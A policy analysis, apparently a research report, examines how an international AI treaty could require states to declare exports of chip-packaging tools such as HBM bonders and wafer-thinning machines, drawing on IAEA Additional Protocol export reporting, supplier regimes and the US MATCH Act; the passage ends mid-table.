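# Declaring exports of AI chip-packaging tools on the model of the IAEA Additional Protocol

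## AI chip packaging tools and why a treaty would track them

Requiring states to declare exports of AI chip-packaging tools could help check compliance with an international treaty on artificial intelligence. These tools are the machines that thin, stack and join the chips inside AI hardware. States whose companies export them would report each export to the treaty's verification body. The model is the Additional Protocol, under which states report exports of listed nuclear equipment to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

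No AI treaty of this kind is in force, and nobody operates such a scheme for packaging tools. Declaring nuclear exports is established practice. For AI, there are draft treaties and academic proposals, some of which cover chipmaking equipment in general terms. Extending these to packaging tools relies on an analogy that fits some parts of the system better than others.

### From wafer to accelerator

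Companies train and run large AI models on accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, which are processors built for the repetitive arithmetic these models need. An accelerator looks like one chip but contains several. One or more logic dies (a die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer) do the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them supply the data. Ordinary memory sits farther away on the circuit board and delivers data too slowly to keep the processor busy. Advanced packaging means joining chips this closely in one unit. It includes both building the memory stacks and mounting them beside the processor.

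HBM starts as wafers of DRAM, the common type of computer memory. The memory maker builds the circuits on the front of the wafer, along with through-silicon vias, tiny copper columns that will later carry signals up and down a stack of chips. The wafer is still much too thick to stack, so it goes to a thinning tool. The plant first fixes it face down to a stiff carrier, because very thin silicon bends and cracks. A grinding wheel then removes most of the silicon from the back. Polishing removes the layer the wheel damaged and helps expose the ends of the copper columns.

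The height limit for the finished stack determines how thin the wafer must be. The trade news site Evertiq (2025) reported that JEDEC, which sets memory standards, relaxed the limit for HBM4, the current generation, to 775 micrometres. A standard 300-millimetre wafer is about that thick before thinning, so a single unthinned die would reach the limit. Stacking sixteen memory dies on a base die leaves an average of less than 46 micrometres for each layer, including its joint.

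Next, a saw or laser cuts the thinned wafer into dies, and a bonder stacks them. A thermocompression bonder lines up each die over the one below and presses the two together under heat, so that small metal bumps between them form the connections. Some manufacturers fill the space around the bumps by laying down a film before bonding. Others melt all the joints in the stack at once in an oven and then fill the gaps with moulding compound. The choice of method affects how many stacks one bonder can produce in a day.

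A hybrid bonder joins the copper wiring and insulating film on the faces of two chips directly, without the bumps, according to *어플라이드, 베시 지분 20%로…AI칩 '하이브리드 본딩' 경쟁 가열* (권, 2026), an article in the Korean outlet iNews24. The layers sit closer together than with the older method, which makes hybrid bonding better suited to stacks of 16, 20 or more layers. The connections are also faster and use less power. However, the surfaces have to be almost perfectly flat and clean, and the machine has far less room for error in lining them up. Some hybrid bonders join one whole wafer to another, while others place single dies on a wafer, which lets the plant discard bad dies before stacking them.

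Some experts expected HBM4 to need hybrid bonding, but a looser height limit let manufacturers stay with thermocompression, Evertiq reported. The head of research at SEMES, Samsung's equipment subsidiary, expects hybrid tools to come into serious use only around HBM5, according to 권. Samsung is nevertheless preparing a production line with about 50 hybrid bonders for memory and logic chips at its Pyeongtaek campus, Wang (2026) reported in July in *Samsung weighs Besi's Korean rivals for 50-bonder hybrid bonding line*. Any list of tools would have to cover both kinds of bonder for years.

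Once the stacks are ready, another plant, often in another country, mounts them beside the logic dies on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very fine wiring. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC calls its version of this step CoWoS. This step also uses bonders. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time* (2026) describes thermocompression machines that join processors and HBM in a single package on an interposer. ("2.5D" is the industry's term for placing chips side by side on an interposer rather than on top of each other.) Packaging used to be the low-cost part of chipmaking, but in *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* (2026), the research firm TechInsights treats it as a growing constraint on memory performance.

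### The companies that make the tools

South Korean firms dominate thermocompression bonders for HBM. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71% Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year* (2025) cites TechInsights figures that put Hanmi at 71.2 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, with SEMES a distant second. TrendForce, a market research firm, names the Dutch company Besi and the Singapore-based ASMPT among the global firms that still lead in hybrid bonders. Thinning tools come largely from Japanese companies. The shares in the table cover only thermocompression bonders for HBM from January to September 2025, and the home state is where the company has its headquarters.

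| Maker | Home state | Relevant tools | Share of HBM thermocompression bonder revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanmi Semiconductor | South Korea | Thermocompression bonders; hybrid bonders in development | 71.2% |
| SEMES | South Korea | Thermocompression bonders; hybrid bonders in development | 13.1% |
| ASMPT | Singapore | Thermocompression and hybrid bonders | 5.6% |
| Yamaha Robotics | Japan | Thermocompression bonders | 5.6% |
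| Hanwha Semitech | South Korea | Thermocompression and hybrid bonders | Within the remaining 4.5% |
| Kulicke and Soffa | Singapore | Thermocompression bonders | Within the remaining 4.5% |
| Besi | Netherlands | Hybrid bonders (die to wafer) | – |
| Applied Materials | United States | Surface preparation for hybrid bonding, in a joint system with Besi | – |
| EV Group | Austria | Hybrid bonders (mainly wafer to wafer) | – |
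| SUSS | Germany | Hybrid bonders | – |
| Disco | Japan | Thinning and cutting tools | – |
| Tokyo Seimitsu | Japan | Thinning and cutting tools | – |

These shares need some caution. Hanmi's revenue of 247.7 million dollars implies a total market of about 348 million, which leaves about 16 million for all firms outside the top four combined. Yet Hanwha alone had won orders worth 80.5 billion won, roughly 54 million dollars, by May 2025, according to *한미반도체 VS 한화세미텍, TC본더 특허분쟁 조정 돌입…재판 연기* (권, 2026). Orders come before deliveries and revenue, which may explain the whole gap. But the ranking reached the press through Hanmi, which was then fighting Hanwha in court over bonder patents.

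The field is also changing quickly. For years Hanmi was effectively the only supplier of these bonders to SK hynix, one of the three companies that make HBM. Hanwha won its first contract there in March 2025, and that December TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025) relayed news of a third supplier. LG Electronics reportedly plans to mass-produce hybrid bonders by 2028. In October 2026 Applied Materials agreed to raise its stake in Besi from 9 to about 20 per cent, with the shares to be delivered after a US antitrust review. Most of these newcomers and investors come from states that already host a toolmaker, which matters more to a scheme of state declarations than the number of companies does. China is the exception. 박 (2026), in *中 반도체 장비사, 전공정 넘어 후공정까지 국산화 속도*, finds that Chinese equipment makers are moving into hybrid bonding and wafer thinning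 for the home market.

Outsiders often cannot tell where the machines go. In September 2026 Hanmi's 2.5D bonders became the first from South Korea to pass production qualification at a Taiwanese foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. 이 (2026), in *한미반도체, 대만 파운드리 기업에 패키징 장비 대량 공급…양산 라인 확보*, notes that the parties kept the customer's name and the contract size secret, and that the order probably fell just short of the value at which Hanmi must disclose it. An export declaration would report a sale like this to the verification body without making it public.

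### What an AI treaty would limit

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. What needs to be verified depends on the treaty, which could cover many things, from sharing knowledge of risks to rules for AI in weapons. Packaging tools matter mainly to proposals that limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model.

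The most detailed of these is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It aims to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans before researchers know how to make it safe. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the basic steps of computer arithmetic) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments would need largely the same infrastructure even if they wanted only to slow or steer AI development rather than halt it.

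Limits on computation depend on control over chips. The draft requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower computation threshold and two years to reach the upper one. On the same assumptions, a hidden cluster a hundred times as large would reach the upper threshold in a week. The verification body therefore has to worry about quantities of chips in the low thousands, a very small share of world output.

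A hidden cluster can be built from existing chips that someone has kept back or from newly obtained ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU* that if every new chip goes into a monitored facility, the hidden stock cannot grow, and the search for hidden chips is a job for the treaty's first years. If new chips leak, the search never ends. The search is already hard because many chips cannot be traced to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them, and that hundreds of thousands or perhaps millions of the others have no known owner.

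Proposals for AI treaties rely heavily on tracking chip production. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips and their supply chain to hunting for secret data centres, in part because so few companies make up the chain. TSMC makes nearly all the advanced logic dies and dominates the packaging step. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Barnett thinks new production is considerably easier to track than chips already sold, but warns that tracking it would become much harder if the supply chain spread out.

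Inspectors can watch plants they know about, but they first have to find any that nobody has declared. Tracking tools can help because such a plant has to acquire its machines before it can produce anything. If it buys them abroad, the seller and the exporting state both know of the sale. The machines are also few enough to track: a large hybrid bonding line has about 50 bonders, while accelerators leave factories by the million and one person can carry several.

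ASML's lithography machines are even easier to track than packaging tools, which limits how much tracking the packaging tools would add. Koopmanschap and Barten think covert chip fabrication plants (fabs) cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because of the size and complexity they would need, and expect this to hold for some years. A secret packaging plant would be easier to build and needs no EUV machine, but it is useless without a supply of logic dies and memory wafers. A bonder that is unaccounted for therefore matters in fewer cases. One is when unpackaged dies are diverted from a fab that inspectors watch imperfectly. Another is when a state already has its own fabs but lacks the means to stack memory or join it to a processor. In both cases packaging is the missing step, so inspectors could learn something from records of who has bought packaging tools that they could not learn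 from records of lithography machines.

### What treaty authors propose for equipment

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) imagines a treaty under which states report the existence, location and identifying details of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A state could violate it by under-reporting what its declared machines produce, hiding extra machines in a declared fab, or building a secret fab. To detect a secret fab, Baker suggests satellites and other intelligence, inspections of suspect sites, and monitoring of fab suppliers' sales for undeclared purchases of machines or materials.

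This design contains much of what an export-declaration scheme needs, since it would compare the holder's account of its machines with the seller's. Baker presents it to show that methods already used in nuclear arms control could work, and states explicitly that it is not a policy suggestion. Baker also refers to chip-making machines in general and does not specify whether these include bonders.

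Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require much more than reporting. Its first paragraph requires a technical body to coordinate the monitoring of AI chip production and its key inputs, so that "unmonitored supply chains are not established". Monitored activities include making HBM and logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly. Production would have to stop wherever monitoring is not feasible. A later paragraph would let the treaty's Executive Council cap the yearly output of AI chips, so that no state could build enough capacity to leave the treaty and race ahead.

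No party may sell or transfer machines for making AI chips unless the technical body authorises and tracks the transfer. Transfers of finished chips between parties carry a presumption of approval, but each transfer of a machine, even within a single state, needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. This follows an assessment of the risk that the recipient will divert the machine or withdraw from the treaty. Sales to states outside the treaty carry a presumption of denial. The drafters treat machines more strictly because a production line can go on making chips for many years, while a chip is useful for only a few. They worry about a state that joins, builds up its industry and then leaves.

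Article VI leaves the definitions of AI chips, production facilities and "relevant hardware" to an annex that nobody has written yet, and it does not mention bonders or thinning tools. The drafters' commentary suggests starting with HBM production, logic fabrication and the steps after them, along with key inputs, for which its example is the EUV machine. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a 2025 catalogue of possible interventions, gives the same example when it lists limits on access to critical equipment.

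*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes an international body, modeled on the IAEA or its counterpart for chemical weapons, with a register of items critical to advanced chip production. The third of the register's three tiers is packaging equipment. It lists wafer-to-wafer and die-to-wafer hybrid bonding machines, and equipment for producing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packages such as TSMC's CoWoS. Thermocompression bonders would presumably fall under the HBM entry, and grinders might too, but the register names neither. Toolmakers, component producers and advanced fabs would have to make declarations and keep tamper-resistant records of transfers, and customs authorities would help prevent diversion.

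The register described by Al Ramiah and colleagues is the closest published proposal to the one examined here. The important difference is that it gives reporting duties to firms, coordinated by the international body, whereas under the Additional Protocol the state reports and answers for any omission. Baker's design, Article VI and the register all relate to the tools to some degree, but none proposes that exporting states declare their exports of bonders or thinning tools.

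Overall, this literature covers equipment less than chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found export controls on fab equipment in two, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Six of the eight track chip production, and seven include a registry of chip locations. The comparison has no separate entry for packaging tools. Koopmanschap and Barten see a growing case for tracking equipment to strengthen the controls, because simpler and smaller fabs could produce enough chips for dangerous models as those models come to need less computation.

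A duty to declare exports demands less of states than Article VI, which would let either Washington or Beijing block any transfer of AI chipmaking equipment between members. With a declaration duty, sales would go ahead under the exporting state's own licensing rules, and the state would report them to the verification body. Memory makers order bonders by the dozen, and toolmakers such as Hanmi and Besi depend largely on foreign customers, so the toolmakers' governments have an obvious reason to prefer the lighter duty. That duty is also weaker, because a report alone cannot stop a sale. The two are compatible, because Article VI requires the technical body to track each transfer but does not specify how it gets the information, and a standard report from the exporting state could supply it.

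## How states report nuclear exports under the Additional Protocol

Most states without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. They declare all their nuclear material, mainly uranium and plutonium, and inspectors check that none of it goes into weapons. The Additional Protocol is a second agreement that supplements the first, and its standard text is the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997). A state with a comprehensive agreement has to accept the whole text if it adopts the protocol, while the five recognised nuclear-weapon states choose which measures to adopt. Export reports are a small part of what a state then declares, alongside research projects, uranium mines and the buildings on its nuclear sites. The IAEA can therefore compare export reports with a large body of other information about each country. The organisation running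 an AI treaty would have to build up such information from nothing.

### Origins in Iraq

Before 1990 the IAEA received regular reports on shipments of nuclear material. States with comprehensive safeguards agreements reported what entered and left their territory. In 1974 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union promised to report what they sent to states without nuclear weapons, and France and China later did the same. *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern) traces this history and notes that the IAEA could compare the shipper's report with the receiver's.

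Before the Additional Protocol, states did not have to report exports of nuclear equipment to the IAEA. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state to export specialised nuclear equipment to a state without nuclear weapons only if the nuclear material used with it is under safeguards. The exporting government was supposed to get that assurance from the buyer's government.

From 1990 onwards, IAEA investigators discovered how far Iraq's secret nuclear programme had relied on imported equipment and materials. In February 1992 the IAEA's secretariat proposed that states be required to report nuclear exports and that the agency verify the reports. The Board of Governors, the group of member states that takes most of the IAEA's decisions, did not accept this. A revised proposal in June dropped verification but kept a universal duty to report, and the Board was not ready to accept that either.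 Many of its members were willing to report voluntarily, however, so in February 1993 the Board endorsed a Voluntary Reporting Scheme. The scheme took its list of equipment from the Trigger List of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, "as a practical measure and for reasons of convenience only".

Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, praised the scheme in 1997 but pointed out that it was voluntary and that not all states took part. In May of that year the Board approved the model protocol, which binds every state that brings one into force. Getting from the first proposal to a binding text had taken five years, even though Iraq had recently shown what unreported sales could lead to. The negotiators adopted the voluntary scheme's list as Annex II with relatively little debate, since states had already accepted it, and the Board has not amended it since.

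The binding duty to report still doesn't cover the dual-use items Iraq had bought, which have ordinary industrial uses as well as nuclear ones. Annex II covers only equipment especially designed or prepared for nuclear use, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group deals with dual-use goods in separate guidelines for export licensing. Bonders and thinning tools are also used for chips unrelated to AI, so they look more like the dual-use goods, which states do not have to report.

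### What the protocol requires

Under Article 2.a.(ix)(a), a state must tell the IAEA about each export of an Annex II item, including the item's identity, the quantity, the location of intended use in the receiving state, and the date or expected date of export. Under Article 2.a.(ix)(b), a state that imports such items must confirm what the exporter reported only if the IAEA specifically asks.

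Most equipment has no minimum reporting quantity. Annex II sets thresholds for a few items, such as zirconium tubes, heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite, but a state must report the export of even a single centrifuge rotor tube. A state reports exports of raw uranium for non-nuclear purposes only when they exceed ten tonnes a year to the same country. Above that threshold, the importing state must also report every year, without being asked. An importing state reports equipment only when the IAEA asks it to confirm an export that an exporting state has already reported. If the exporter leaves out a sale, this procedure will not reveal it, and the IAEA has to find out some other way. An AI treaty could avoid this weakness by applying the uranium rule to packaging tools, though the states that buy them would have more paperwork.

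Most reports under the Additional Protocol are updated yearly, by 15 May, but Article 3 requires export reports every quarter. These are due within 60 days of the end of the quarter, and an importing state has 60 days to answer a request for confirmation. The delay is longest when an item ships on the first day of a quarter. The table shows the timeline for an item shipped on 1 January, assuming that both states use all the time they have.

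| Event | Deadline | Date | Days since shipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item leaves the exporting state | – | 1 January | 0 |
| Quarter ends | – | 31 March | 89 |
| Exporting state reports to the IAEA | 60 days after the quarter ends | 30 May | 149 |
| IAEA asks the importing state to confirm | None; same day assumed | 30 May | 149 |
| Importing state replies | 60 days after the request | 29 July | 209 |

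The IAEA may thus learn of an export about five months after it happened and receive the importer's confirmation about seven months after the export, even if it asks at once. For an item that leaves on the last day of a quarter, these times fall to about two and four months. The protocol sets no deadline for the IAEA's request, so confirmation can take much longer.

Almost all of these reports cover exports that have already happened. A state may give an expected date of export, but it does not have to report before the item leaves. The negotiators did require advance notice for certain nuclear waste, and a state must tell the IAEA 180 days before it begins further processing of it. For equipment, they settled for a record of sales that the exporting government has already allowed, and the IAEA has no power to stop a shipment.

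A reporting delay of several months matters less for enrichment plant parts, because the plant takes years to build. A company could probably install a bonder in an existing clean room much faster. Under the nuclear reporting schedule, the verification body might not learn of the machine until it was already stacking memory. A treaty for packaging tools would therefore need shorter deadlines or advance notice to give inspectors a chance to act before production starts.

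### From the company to the IAEA

The state must report nuclear exports to the IAEA, using information from companies' shipping records. The *Report Handbook for Sites of IAEA-Selected Facilities* (2011) explains how the US Department of Commerce and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear sites, collect this information. The handbook applies to nuclear sites that the IAEA has selected from a list of eligible US facilities. The Commission's other licensees use a parallel set of forms.

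Suppose such a site ships a listed item abroad in February. It fills in Form AP-M, the export report, and adds a page of contact details and a certificate, signed by a responsible official, that the information is true and complete to the best of their knowledge. The forms must reach the Commerce Department by 15 April, 15 days after the quarter ends. The department uses the reports to compile the US declaration, which is due at the IAEA about six weeks later. If the company later finds an error, it has 30 days to correct it.

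The paperwork is light. The two agencies expected about 129 organisations to spend a combined 844 hours a year on all the protocol's forms, at a cost of $43,205, or about 6.5 hours and $335 each. It takes more effort for governments to find the companies that should be reporting and check what they submit.

In a guide to good practice, the IAEA (2016) suggests that the national authority look for exporters first among firms that have applied for a licence to export a listed item, and ask nuclear operators and the trade ministry for other names. The authority needs the legal power to demand information from these companies. If the state also writes the protocol's requirements into its licensing rules, the authority can copy details directly from licence applications into the declaration. Some companies report items that are not on the list because they are afraid of breaking the law, and the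 authority then has to explain which items they need to report. The IAEA also advises the authority to check each company's report for gaps and for consistency with earlier ones, and to tell companies about their mistakes, before it submits the declaration.

States can report exports most easily when the item already needs an export licence. Blix observed in 1997 that the protocol would oblige states to have some mechanism of export control, if only to know what was entering or leaving. Similarly, a government that lets its companies ship packaging tools such as bonders without a licence would have to at least require them to notify it of each sale.

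*Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (Rockwood, 2018) surveyed 20 states with Additional Protocols, from countries with large nuclear industries to some with almost none. All of them reported extra work, especially at the start, because they had to change laws, find money and staff, and train officials and companies. They also said the benefits outweighed the work. These included better control of exports and imports and, for almost all of the states, fewer IAEA inspection visits. All 20 states had chosen to join, so they may view the protocol more favorably than states that stayed out. An AI treaty could not offer fewer inspections as a benefit until it had an inspection system in place.

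States submit the declaration to the IAEA as a table with one row per shipment. A row can cover several items of the same type if they go to the same destination. In its *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), the IAEA asks for more detail than the protocol requires. The state should add any details that help identify an item, such as its dimensions, capacity, serial number, and the manufacturer's name and address. It should give the location of intended use as the name and address of the organisation that will use the item. The guidelines are not binding, but with minor exceptions every state that had filed declarations before 2004 followed them.

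In the IAEA's worked example, the fictional state of Ruritania reports shipping three copper vapour lasers, listed by serial number, to a named company in "Exportania" on 15 May 2001. The declaration is dated 11 August, 88 days after the shipment and more than two weeks before the deadline.

In the next quarter Ruritania exports nothing on the list, but it still files a declaration, with the words "Nothing to declare" in the header. A 2020 fact sheet from the U.S. Department of Energy lists these "null declarations" among a state's quarterly obligations. These declarations let the IAEA distinguish a state that had no exports from one that did not report. They also make concealment riskier, because a government hiding a sale has to file a false statement every quarter instead of not reporting. Most members of an AI treaty would make no packaging tools and would only have to file four such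 forms a year.

To check an export, the IAEA sends the importing state the exporter's description of the items, the quantity and the destination, and asks whether the details are right and when the items arrived. In one example, Ruritania confirms that it received 24 reactor control rods on 1 November 2001 and lists their individual numbers. If the items have not arrived, the state enters "not received". The IAEA wants the answer to be specific enough to support a request to visit the items' location. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission passes the question to the company, which has 30 working days to return Form AP-N, or about six weeks of the 60 days the government has to reply.

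### Who reports, and how reliably

As of 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with a safeguards agreement had an Additional Protocol in force (IAEA 2025). Of those 144, 138 had comprehensive agreements, and the other six were the five nuclear-weapon states and India. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists 47 states that had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol at the end of 2024.

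Several of the states without a protocol are important. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) has no entry for Argentina, which exports nuclear technology, and shows that Algeria signed a protocol in 2018 but has not brought it into force. Iran signed one in 2003 and stopped applying it in 2021. Brazil, Egypt, Israel, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia also had none at the end of 2019, according to *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020). That report is restricted, but a law blog has posted it online.

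A state with an Additional Protocol must report its sales of listed equipment even when the buyer is a state without one. Goodman and Stern note that the IAEA can learn things about the buyer from these reports that it would not otherwise know. The buyer has no duty under the protocol to confirm anything, so the IAEA has only the seller's account. For packaging tools, a few supplier states could therefore provide information about buyers all over the world, including those outside the treaty. But if a supplier were outside the treaty, member importers could not make up for its missing reports, however many there were, because they would report only when asked.

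South Korea, Japan, Singapore, the Netherlands, Germany, Austria and the United States, which host all the toolmakers in the earlier table, already have Additional Protocols. The IAEA also receives declarations from Taiwan, where TSMC is based. These governments know how to collect export data from companies and send it to an international body every quarter. But their nuclear safeguards offices have no particular knowledge of chipmaking, so the officials who license technology exports would probably handle declarations of packaging tools.

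The Voluntary Reporting Scheme still exists, but few states use it. By the end of 2019, 36 states and the European Commission had committed to take part, but only Argentina, Germany, Sweden and the United States reported that year on trade in equipment or non-nuclear material. Goodman and Stern find that few participants had submitted reports for 2022 either, and they conclude that mandatory reporting has replaced the scheme. These figures are weak evidence that voluntary reporting fails, because most participants now send the same information under their protocols. Blix's complaint is stronger evidence, because he made it when there was no binding alternative. Argentina, which has no protocol, can still report through the voluntary scheme.

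Declarations required under the Additional Protocol are often late or missing. In 2019 the IAEA received declarations from about 80 per cent of the states with a protocol, and 23 states sent none at all. Sixteen of those 23 had never filed their first declaration. Another 18 states filed significantly late, and ten of them had done so before. In each of the seven years to 2019, more than 30 per cent of states with protocols had late or missing declarations.

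These figures cover all declarations under the protocol, and the IAEA does not give separate figures for exports. They probably make export reporting look worse than it is. Of the 23 states that sent nothing, 21 have so little nuclear activity that the IAEA suspends most of its normal procedures for them, and such states are unlikely to export reactor parts. Even very small states can evidently report regularly, since the Holy See, which has no nuclear facilities, filed 13 declarations in 2019, about the number needed for a full set of yearly updates and four quarterly export reports. Lateness is more serious for the five of the 18 late states that had at least one nuclear facility under safeguards.

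Statistics on punctuality also don't show whether declarations are complete. The IAEA found that in 20 states with nuclear facilities, the national authority had limited ability to independently verify what operators told it. If an exporter in such a state leaves out a sale, the government may in good faith submit an incomplete declaration on time and in the right format.

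## How supplier states coordinate, and who would have to join

The Additional Protocol leaves each government to decide which nuclear exports to allow. The main exporting states coordinate those decisions in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 member governments agree on conditions of sale and tell one another about sales they refuse. The Group's rules apply to its own members before a sale, while under the Protocol governments report exports to the IAEA, usually after the goods have left. People often confuse the two because they use closely related lists of equipment.

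When a company applies to export a filament-winding machine, which can make centrifuge rotor tubes but also ordinary carbon-fibre parts, its government checks the application against the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. If the government refuses, it notifies the other members, who should consult it before approving essentially the same sale. The IAEA plays no part in this. If the company instead exports finished rotor tubes with its government's approval, the government reports the export to the IAEA, and the other members do not receive the report.

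The Group has no inspectors and cannot verify what a buyer does with a machine. The IAEA has inspectors, but the Protocol does not oblige states to report refused exports, even though a refused order can reveal as much about a buyer's plans as a delivered one.

### How the nuclear suppliers organised

Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards on exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce the materials that can fuel a bomb. The treaty does not list this equipment, so in 1971 a group of parties and prospective parties formed a committee to agree on what the rule meant. The committee later took the name of its first chair, the Swiss professor Claude Zangger. As Goodman and Stern recount, the Zangger Committee published two memoranda in 1974, one setting out procedures for exporting states and the other containing the first Trigger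 List.

In the same year, India tested a nuclear explosive using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven exporting states began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on stricter rules. They included the Soviet Union, as well as France, which had not joined the treaty. These states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978. Its Trigger List is slightly longer than the Zangger Committee's because it also covers plants that convert natural uranium. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the Group added a second list for dual-use goods. Members should not approve exports of these goods for nuclear plants outside safeguards or for work on nuclear explosives.

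The Group decides by consensus, so a single member can block a new list entry or a new participant. China, a member since 2004, has opposed India's admission for years. Even so, Goodman and Stern count 13 amendments to the Trigger List since negotiators copied it into the Additional Protocol as Annex II, which has not changed. Governments seem to find it easier to update a guideline, even when every member has a veto, than to update an annex to a binding agreement.

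The guidelines are political commitments, and each member applies them through its own licensing law. No treaty rule like Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers chip equipment. An AI treaty could include such a rule, for example by forbidding parties to supply bonders to any plant that is closed to inspectors. A duty to report exports could work without such a rule, because it would bind each state separately and would not require suppliers to agree on who may buy.

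### Controls on chip equipment

The closest counterpart to the Group for chip equipment is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states have coordinated controls on conventional arms and dual-use technology since 1996. Members keep common control lists and twice a year report totals for their sales of the more sensitive dual-use goods to non-members. Only other members see these reports, and totals would be of little use for tracing a particular machine.

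Wassenaar works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block new controls. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, members largely stopped agreeing on important new controls, and the United States and several partners began adding the blocked entries to their national lists instead. China and Singapore have never been members, although Singapore, home of the bonder makers ASMPT and Kulicke and Soffa, has a control list that closely follows Wassenaar's.

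The main restrictions on selling chipmaking tools to China came about outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States imposed controls in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced theirs in 2023 after talks with Washington. The three governments did not publish the outcome of those talks. South Korea, which makes most of the thermocompression bonders for HBM, was not part of the deal.

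A newer grouping, Pax Silica, includes more of the toolmaking states. The United States launched it in December 2025 with a declaration on AI supply chains, and Japan, South Korea and Singapore were among the first to sign. The declaration sets out shared aims but creates no common control list and no system for reporting shipments.

### The MATCH Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, is a bill that would press allies to align their controls with those of the United States. Under its April text, US agencies would have 150 days, with one possible extension of 90 days, to certify that every "allied supplier country" had adopted comparable controls. If a country had not, the agencies would have to extend US controls to equipment exported from it. The law would expire after five years.

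The Dutch government has led the opposition, mainly on behalf of the lithography company ASML, which makes about a fifth of its revenue in China. "We will not simply be told what to do," said the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma (Stan, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, 2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

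The bill's supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to this on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). By then, negotiators had softened the rules on servicing, so that companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China instead of facing a ban. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported a warning from Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, that the bill was too broad and might have to wait until the new year. Whether the defence package would include the bill had not been settled at the time of that report. The House Armed Services Committee released the package's final text the same evening (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*).

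Among other equipment, the April text names immersion lithography machines and the tools that etch and fill the through-silicon vias in memory stacks. The drafters evidently had stacked memory in mind, but the text does not mention the tools that thin the wafers or the bonders that join the layers.

Those machines could still fall within the definition of covered equipment. US agencies could add any tool that no "country of concern" makes both in high volume and to the market leader's standard. The definition also covers all chipmaking equipment that already needs a licence for "any destination in a country of concern". Cuba and North Korea are countries of concern, and the United States requires a licence to send them almost any machine. Read literally, the clause would cover every bonder under US jurisdiction, though the drafters may have meant only equipment already controlled for China.

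Another part of the bill, which restricts exports according to the buyer, would probably affect more sales of packaging tools. Allies would have to block exports of any "applicable item" to a covered facility, meaning any plant in China that makes advanced chips or any plant tied to certain Chinese companies. An applicable item is anything the United States could bring under its export rules, including foreign products with any US content. Almost any modern bonder would qualify. South Korea would therefore have to stop Hanmi from selling one to CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, even if bonders never appeared on an equipment list. It is less clear whether the restriction would cover sales to an independent Chinese packaging company. Existing fabs in China owned by foreign companies, such as Samsung and SK hynix, would be exempt.

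The MATCH Act would thus deny packaging tools to many Chinese buyers without giving an international body any information. US agencies would send Congress yearly lists of covered equipment and facilities, but these would not record shipments. The bill's definition of allied supplier countries would suit a reporting scheme better. It includes any state that makes covered equipment and is not a country of concern, rather than naming particular states. Under a similar rule, a state would join the reporting scheme when one of its companies began to make a listed tool.

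### The smallest useful membership

A scheme for bonders and thinning tools could begin with four states: South Korea, Japan, Singapore and the Netherlands. The table adds members one step at a time, using TechInsights market shares for January to September 2025 and assigning each company to the state where it is headquartered. Some companies build their machines elsewhere, so a different state may see the shipment.

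| Members | Share of HBM thermocompression bonder revenue | Other tools the newest member adds |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | At least 84.3% | Hybrid bonders from Hanwha |
| + Japan | At least 89.9% | Most thinning tools |
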